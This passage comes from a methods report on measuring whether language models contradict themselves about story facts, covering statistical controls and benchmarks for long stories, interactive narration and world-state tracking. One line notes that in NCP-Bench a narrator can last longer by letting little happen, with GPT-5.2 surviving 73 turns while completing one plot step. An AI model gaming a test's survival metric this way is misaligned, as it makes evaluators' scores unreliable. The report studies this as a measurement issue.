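6. **Repeat with other places and other facts.** A model might resist the idea that the letter is in a piano but be tempted by the desk, so the tester should report results for tempting and unlikely changes separately.

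The changed version has to be false. "The letter is in the hall" would still be true, because the coat is in the hall. Maharana and colleagues had the same problem and removed changes that replaced a word with a synonym, a broader term or a part of the same thing.

The method solves the problem of omission because the model has to rank both versions, even if its own summary would never mention the letter. But a preference between two summaries that someone else wrote may not predict what the model would write. The tester also needs the probability the model assigns to a given text, which many companies don't provide for their best models. Asking the model to pick the better summary would avoid the need for probabilities, but it would turn summarising into another multiple-choice question.

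Preferences can also depend on wording. The summary has already mentioned a desk, which may make "desk" more probable in the last sentence whatever happened to the letter. The tester can check this by repeating the comparison with a version of the story in which Tomas doesn't move the letter. If *D* for the summary is −0.7 with the original story and −3 with the altered one, the move affected the model's preference, but not enough to outweigh the effect of the earlier word. If *D* is −0.7 with both stories, the preference doesn't depend on where Tomas put the letter.

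### Random sampling and unequal difficulty

A model's answers and summaries may disagree simply because its output varies from run to run, so a tester needs to run each task more than once to get a baseline. Ohmer and colleagues measured this baseline for questions about Olympic downhill medallists. GPT-3.5's answers matched 88.9% of the time when it got the same English question twice, but only 61.5% of the time when the second question was a paraphrase. The difference of 27 points is a better measure of the effect of rewording than the 38.5% of answers that didn't match after paraphrasing.

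For linked tasks, there is a simple formula. Suppose a model puts the letter in either the coat or the desk, choosing the desk with probability *p* in its answers and *q* in its summaries. Then

disagreement between tasks − average disagreement within tasks = (*p* − *q*)²

If *p* is 10% and *q* is 40%, an answer and a summary disagree 42% of the time. Two answers disagree 18% of the time and two summaries 48%, an average of 33%. The change of task therefore accounts for 9 of the 42 percentage points, and would account for none if *p* and *q* were equal.

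In this example, the model is also wrong more often in its summaries. When a model is less accurate in one task than in another, some of its answers must disagree, so a tester should check whether one task is simply harder. One control is to use facts that the model gets right about equally often in both tasks. The tester should choose these facts from one batch of runs and test them with another, because a fact can look equally easy in a few runs by chance.

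Matching the difficulty can hide a real failure. If summarising is what causes a model to make errors about the letter, dropping the facts it gets wrong in summaries will remove those errors from the results. It is therefore better to report the results both with and without matching.

A task can also be hard because the model misunderstands the instructions. In another experiment, Ohmer and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge whether one sentence follows from another. When they translated only the sentences into German, its replies matched those it gave to the original prompt 88.5% of the time. When they translated only the instructions, the match fell to 57.9%. For stories, a tester could word the request for a summary in several ways. If the disagreement appears with only one wording, the model has probably misread the request.

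Difficulty also varies between books. In *Beyond Linear Context*, a September 2026 paper on questions about thirty novels, one system's accuracy ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the novel. If a tester took the answers from one set of novels and the summaries from another, this variation could easily hide any effect of the task. Both tasks should therefore use the same facts from the same books. Testers should also treat each novel as a unit when calculating the margin of error, since a hundred questions about one very confusing novel provide less information than a hundred questions about many novels.

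### Agreement by chance

Answers can also match for reasons that have nothing to do with the story. A model that says "yes" to 90% of questions, regardless of their content, will give matching answers to two unrelated questions 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The usual control is κ, which Geirhos and colleagues used to correct for chance agreement. For GPT-4o on NoCha, actual agreement is 58.2%, below the 64.2% expected by chance, so κ is about −0.17.

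*The Future of Facts* (2026) gives an example with two models instead of two tasks. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 judged whether statements were correct. Both models misjudged the same 3% of one set of false statements and the same 40% of another set. The 3% was 3.3 times what independent mistakes would produce, while the 40% was only 1.4 times. The models made so many mistakes on the second set that many were bound to coincide, so the 40% is weaker evidence of shared errors than it looks.

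Some mistakes are especially likely, so even after correcting for chance, a tester should compare the result with how often different models make the same mistake.

### Mistakes by the marker

Long answers need a person or an LLM judge to mark them, and either can be wrong. Suppose a model gives the same location for the letter in its answer and its summary. A marker checks each one against the story and decides whether it is right. If the marker makes the wrong decision with probability *e* each time, independently, then the two outputs get different marks with probability

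*m* = 2*e*(1 − *e*)

If a marker is wrong 7% of the time, *m* is 2 × 0.07 × 0.93, or about 13%, so a perfectly consistent model would appear to contradict itself on about 13% of facts. In *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark about characters' beliefs, LLM judges agreed with human markers on 85% to 88% of decisions. If the human markers were always right and the judges' errors were independent, the rate of false contradictions would be between 21% and 25%.

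Marking errors affect joint scores even more. If a model answers six questions correctly and a marker is wrong 7% of the time, all six answers get credit only 65% of the time (0.93⁶). FANToM mostly avoids this problem by using lists, multiple-choice answers and yes-or-no replies that a program can check.

If a tester knows the marker's error rate, it is possible to correct the result. When the answers to a question can only be right or wrong in one way, the true rate of disagreement is

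true disagreement = (observed disagreement − *m*) / (1 − 2*m*)

Correcting for a 7% marking error rate reduces an observed disagreement of 20% to about 9%. The correction fails if the marker's errors are not independent. For example, a marker who has misread where Tomas put the letter will mark both outputs wrongly, and the two errors will cancel out.

A better control is to compare the two outputs directly. The marker sees the question, the answer and the relevant part of the summary, and decides whether the answer and the summary can both be true at the same point in the story. This takes one decision instead of two, so a marker that is wrong 7% of the time mislabels 7% of matching pairs instead of 13%. It also catches contradictions between two wrong outputs. If one puts Tomas's coat in the kitchen and the other puts it in the bedroom, comparing each with the story would show only that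 both are wrong.

Comparing outputs may be harder than marking them separately, so the error rate might not stay at 7%. The tester can measure it by mixing in pairs known to be compatible, such as "in the coat" and "in the hall", and others known to conflict. If the marker finds contradictions in 7% of the compatible pairs, finding them in 7% of the model's own pairs is no evidence that the model has contradicted itself.

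## Tests that require a model to keep a story going

Suppose a tester asks a model to write the next scene of Mara's story, and the model writes that Mara opens the desk and takes out her letter. The tester can find the mistake without a second task, because the new scene contradicts the text it continues.

When a model continues a story, earlier statements are usually still in the prompt, so a contradiction is harder to excuse than in a test of linked tasks, where the model answers in separate conversations and can't check what it wrote before.

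The model must also stay consistent with details it invented. Mara's story leaves open whether Tomas reads the letter, but if a model writes in chapter two that he does, the letter's contents can't surprise him in chapter five. A tester therefore has to check the later chapter against the model's own earlier text as well as the original story.

Story-continuation tests measure how coherent a single text is. A model could pass one and still summarise its own story wrongly in a new conversation.

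### Contradictions in long stories

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The model has to write a story from a minimal idea in 751 prompts, continue an opening in 432, expand an outline in 422, and fill in the middle between a given beginning and ending in 395.

The benchmark sorts errors into five categories with 19 subtypes.

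| Category | Some of the subtypes | How it might look in Mara's story |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Conflicting dates or durations, abandoned plot elements | Mara is out for an hour, but Tomas spends that time searching "all afternoon" |
| Characterisation | Lost memories, impossible knowledge | Mara knows who took the letter, though nobody told her |
| World-building | Broken rules, shifting geography | The hall is downstairs in one chapter and upstairs in the next |
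| Factual detail | Changed names, looks or numbers | Tomas's coat is grey and later brown |
| Narrative and style | Shifts of perspective, tone or style | The narrator switches from "she" to "I" in the middle of a scene |

Some of these flaws are not contradictions. A story that never mentions the letter again has abandoned a plot element, but its statements can still all be true together.

An LLM judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, checks each story. It uses a separate prompt for each category to pick out suspicious passages, then pairs them and decides whether each pair conflicts. For every conflict, it has to quote the passages, give their positions and explain the problem. In one story, a box of donated books has a label dated 1983, but a character later recalls that her grandmother gave the books away in the late 1970s. A person can check the verdict against both quotations without rereading the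 whole story.

The main score is the number of errors per 10,000 words, averaged over stories:

error density = errors / (words / 10,000)

A 5,000-word story with one error therefore scores 2.

| Model | Error density | Errors per story | Words per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.113 | 0.09 | 9,050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 0.16 | 5,584 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 0.37 | 8,929 |
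| Grok 4 | 0.670 | 0.19 | 2,765 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.09 | 1,241 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 0.38 | 1,442 |

GPT-4o made as few errors per story as GPT-5, but its stories were about a seventh as long. Li and colleagues found that errors rose roughly in proportion to length, which supports measuring error density, the number of errors divided by length. But a model that writes 1,241 words when asked for at least 8,000 has not been tested on most of the task. *ConWriter* (2026), a paper on a story-writing system, therefore interprets error density together with output length.

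GPT-5's score means that the checker found an error in fewer than one story in ten. To see how much the checker misses, the researchers had another model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. The checker found 55% of them, while two professional web novelists found between 14% and 17% on average.

The checker also reported 72 errors that nobody had planted, or 0.36 per story. That is four times the total it reported in an average story by GPT-5. Some of the 72 may have been real mistakes, and the checker must raise fewer false alarms on GPT-5's stories. But we can't tell from the planted errors how many of the few errors it reports in those stories are real.

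Many contradictions come long after the fact they contradict. The average gap was 31% of the story's length for contradictions about geography, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story, but only 5% for confusions of perspective.

The researchers also measured how uncertain two Qwen models were about each next word. Average uncertainty was 12% higher in passages with errors than in the whole text for one model, and 19% higher for the other. Their conclusion that a model "does not err unknowingly" is too strong, because many of the errors involve names, dates and places, which are often hard to predict even when they are right. It would be fairer to compare the errors with correct names and dates.

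The score becomes less reliable for longer stories. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, point out that the benchmark's released code counts how many of the 19 subtypes occur, so five changes of eye colour count as one error. They also found that a judge doesn't list every contradiction in a very long text. When stories from an early version of their writing system grew from 20,000 to 50,000 words, the measured error density fell by roughly 40%, and it was lower still at 100,000 words, although the writing had not improved. They therefore have the judge report only contradictions that surface in about the last 10,000 words, while checking those words against everything before them.

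In a later study, GPT-5.6 Luna had an error density of 5.4 on stories of about 10,000 words, nearly fifty times GPT-5's score in the original study. A newer model is unlikely to be that much worse, so scores from different versions of the test should not be compared.

### A narrator with a difficult player

In an interactive story, the other participant can lead a model to contradict what has already happened. Suppose a model narrates Mara's story as a game, and the player types, as Mara, "I take my letter out of the desk and post it." The letter is no longer in the desk, so the model should have her find that it is gone rather than let her post it.

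In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) built NCP-Bench to test how models handle such players. They turned the synopses of 100 films into games. On average, each game has 17 facts that are true at the start, 15 plot steps, and 12 commitments. A commitment requires that something stay true for part of the story, that one event come before another, or that the player achieve something, such as obtaining evidence.

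The model under test narrates the story. Gemini 2.5 Flash plays one of the film's characters and tries to break the story, for instance by skipping ahead or accusing someone too early. In an example from *Iron Man*, the player, Tony Stark, announces in the first turn that he is flying away in armour he has not yet started to build.

After every reply, Gemini 2.5 Flash also acts as the checker and looks for three kinds of conflict:

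- **Fact conflict:** The reply contradicts the current list of facts.
- **Commitment conflict:** The reply breaks one of the rules.
- **Player-input conflict:** The reply ignores what the player has just done.

If a second check confirms a conflict, the game ends. Otherwise, the checker updates the list and the game continues, up to a limit of 100 turns. If Tomas moves the letter, for example, the checker would add that it is in his coat and mark "the letter is in the desk" as no longer true.

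GPT-5.2 did best, but after 20 turns only 42% of its games were still free of conflict.

| Narrator | Average turns | Plot steps completed | Games with a fact conflict | With a commitment conflict | With a player-input conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 10% | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 11% | 64% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 13% | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15% | 55% | 32% | 23% |
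| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 12% | 65% | 47% | 12% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 10% | 66% | 54% | 11% |

Fact conflicts were the most common kind of conflict for every model. The percentages are shares of all games, and one reply can cause more than one kind of conflict. GPT-4o-mini failed in 95 games, and 64 of those (67%) had a fact conflict. For GPT-5.2, a little under half of the failed games had one.

Because each game ends at the first conflict, the results look worse than the individual replies do. If the risk is the same in every turn, a 4.2% chance of a conflict per reply leaves only 42% of games intact after 20 turns. On that assumption, about 96% of GPT-5.2's replies passed, though a single conflict may still annoy a player.

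A narrator can also last longer by letting little happen. In the *Iron Man* game, GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns but completed only one of the 13 plot steps. A human author narrating the same game completed all 13 in 19 turns without a conflict. The human result comes from one person and one film, but it shows that a narrator can resist the player and still move the plot forward.

The checker seems fairly reliable. Experts who reviewed 100 final results for GPT-4o-mini disputed four, all of them fact conflicts. Two other models, used as checkers, flagged a fact conflict in 60% and 67% of GPT-4o-mini's games, close to the original 64%.

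The narrator's input matters more. In the paper's algorithm, the narrator receives only the conversation and the player's latest action, although the paper also puts the full plot outline in the narrator's prompt. If the narrator doesn't receive the starting facts, it may have contradicted some of them only because they were missing from its input. Those contradictions would be little evidence of whether it can stay consistent with what it has established.

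A model that gives in to a player may have a sound representation of the story but use it badly. To see how much the pressure mattered, Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a cooperative player. Its games lasted 46 turns on average, compared with 22 under pressure, but 56% still had a fact conflict, compared with 60% under pressure. Pressure therefore brings contradictions on sooner but isn't their only cause. In a game based on *Alien*, a character called Dallas was on the bridge according to the list of facts. The narrator put him in a doorway and said he was "not on the bridge", but didn't explain how he had moved.

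In *When Stories Evolve*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report far fewer contradictions for a newer model, GPT-5.6-sol. They had 12 models continue stories for 20 steps from 42 starting situations, with various ways of dividing the work between agents. GPT-5.6-sol scored 99.0 for consistency, which is the estimated percentage of stories still free of contradictions, averaged over the 20 steps.

The newer model may explain much of the difference from NCP-Bench, but the test was also easier. The player picked at random from actions the model had offered, and the judges counted a contradiction only if the text neither stated nor clearly implied a change that would explain it. Without scores for GPT-5.6-sol on NCP-Bench, we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

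A 10-step test would have missed 56% of the contradictions found by step 20 in stories by the six most advanced models. The researchers also score how much happens in each story, so that a model can't do well overall just by keeping everything the same. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the most eventful stories but was less consistent than GPT-5.6-sol.

In *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) judge interactive stories more broadly. A user describes a feeling, such as being stuck in a routine, and the model builds a story around that feeling turn by turn. An LLM judge and human participants rated nine models. Some models wrote fluent stories but were unreliable or adapted poorly to users who resisted the story's direction.

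Such ratings are a weaker measure of contradictions because they also cover qualities such as empathy and pacing. The story's coherence also depends partly on the surrounding software, which gives the model reminders of goals, clues and unresolved tensions, and replaces a badly formatted reply with safe text.

### Keeping the record of a world

*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which the model keeps a record of a world instead of narrating it. A program called the engine stores the current state, which the model changes through a set of tools. The benchmark has two tracks, maintenance and deduction.

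The maintenance track has 31 cases. In each, a story arrives in several rounds, and the model has to turn every round into changes to the world. For Mara's story, it would have to move the letter from the desk to the coat after Mara leaves and before she returns. There are two scores:

- completion = required events and other items that the model gets right / all those required
- relation = required relations between events that hold / all those required

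The relations concern cause, order and timing. If a model recorded that Mara goes out and that Tomas moves the letter, but put them in the wrong order, it would get credit for both events but not for the relation. The error matters because Mara would still be at home when Tomas moved the letter and could have seen him do it, as she claimed in the faulty role-play.

The same stories come at three levels of difficulty. At the easy level, the world already contains the people, the objects and the actions they can perform. At the hard level, the model has to define the actions itself. At the extreme level, it receives only a map and has to build everything else.

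Scores fell as the researchers removed this structure. Averaged over the eight models, the share of causal relations that held fell from 68% at the easy level to 36% at the extreme level.

A likely reason is that the ready-made structure handles details the model would otherwise have to specify. Suppose the easy version of Mara's house has an action that moves an object and its contents together. When Tomas leaves his coat in the hall, the letter inside it ends up there too. A model that defines the action itself may leave out the contents, so the coat moves to the hall without the letter. Every later event that depends on the letter's location could then go wrong, even if the model interpreted the story correctly.

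Building the world also gives the model more chances to fail, and the completion score includes some of what it has to build. At the hard level, construction was the weakest part for seven of the eight models. A lower score may therefore mean only that the model was worse at writing the world down, not that it understood less of the story. The models that Djaffal and colleagues asked to formalise simple games also had difficulty with this.

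In the six cases of the deduction track, the model predicts how a world will change, and the engine computes the right answer. A prediction is correct only if it names both the detail that changes and its new value. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.72 when the rules were spelled out, but only from 0.03 to 0.15 when the models had general descriptions of the rules. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since nobody can work out exact values from a general description. In another version of the task, the model also chose actions and saw what really changed after each one. Scores with the general descriptions then ranged from 0.16 to 0.53, so information from outside the model seems to help a great deal.

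Qwen-3.8-Max-0902 did best on the maintenance track, scoring 0.81 for completion and 0.74 for relations on the nine cases that every model attempted. Judging by its name, it dates from September 2026, which would make it the newest model with results on any of these tests. The strongest models released since then still seem to have no scores.

### What success with written notes shows

The engine in *World Agent* stores the state of the world, so the model doesn't have to remember it. Novelists keep notes on their characters and plots for the same reason. If a system with good notes never contradicts itself, that is only weak evidence that the model has a single, coherent representation of the story.

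*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) describes NarraWorld, a system of notes for long fiction. In its main example, a man called Leo leaves a key in a drawer, and someone moves it into a hollow book while he is away. If the notes contained only the key's current location, the model might have Leo walk straight to the book. NarraWorld therefore records separately that the key is in the book and that Leo believes it is in the drawer. It also records unresolved plot developments and ways the story might continue. When a fact changes, it keeps the old one and notes when it was true.

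The researchers had GPT-5 write 200 ConStory-Bench stories in stages. They always gave it an outline, a running summary and the previous passage, and varied what else they gave it.

| Additional material | Error density |
|---|---|
| None | 1.350 |
| The full story so far | 0.200 |
| Relevant notes from NarraWorld | 0.185 |

The notes reduced error density by 86%. GPT-5 was the same in all three conditions, so the improvement came from what was in its prompt. The notes were about as useful as the full text, and human readers found almost identical error densities for the two (0.095 and 0.096). This makes the notes valuable when a novel is too long to fit in a prompt.

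Notes seem to help less when the model can already see the whole story. Chen, Li and colleagues gave models a structured record of the story world along with the full story so far. For the most advanced models, this changed the consistency score by only 0.3 points, which was within the margin of error.

The design of the notes also matters. Wan and Chen had models keep separate entries for characters, past events and promises the plot still had to fulfil. On stories of about 10,000 words, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made fewer errors with these entries than with a running summary (4.5 against 6.0 per 10,000 words), but GPT-5.6 Luna made slightly more (4.9 against 4.6). In Ma and colleagues' tests, a memory system reduced the share of GPT-4o-mini's games with a commitment conflict from 26% to 4%. It hardly changed fact conflicts, and player-input conflicts rose from 13% to 38%, perhaps because the memory's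 summaries left out what the player had just done.

Whatever writes the notes still has to understand the story. In NarraWorld, GPT-5-mini writes them, and it has to work out that Leo was away when the key moved. If it gets this wrong, it will record that Leo knows where the key is, and every later scene may match the notes but be wrong about what Leo could know. Even if it gets this right, it may have worked out the fact only once, when it wrote the note, and looked it up after that. So a model that composes its answers on demand could also succeed with notes.

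For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether a writing system remembers a story fact or looks it up. A reader of a murder mystery wants the murderer to be the same person throughout, and either method can achieve that. A publisher or game studio should test the whole system, including its notes, in the way it will be used.

If only one of two models being compared has notes, a higher score for that model may be due to the notes. Notes can also leave out something the story depends on. If they record only where objects are, they will help a model find Mara's letter but not work out what Mara believes. When the researchers removed characters' beliefs from NarraWorld, its average quality score on another test of long fiction fell from 90.2 to 86.0 out of 100.

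A tester can find out whether a model relies on its notes by changing one of them. Suppose Tomas puts the letter in his coat in the text, but the tester changes the note to place it in the piano. If Mara finds it in the piano in the next scene, the model followed the note. If she finds it in the coat, the model relied on the text, but the scene doesn't show whether it formed a lasting representation or just looked up the right sentence. Removing the text wouldn't help, because the model would then have no information about where the letter was. To learn what the model represents as it reads, the tester would have to leave the text in place and examine the model's activations.
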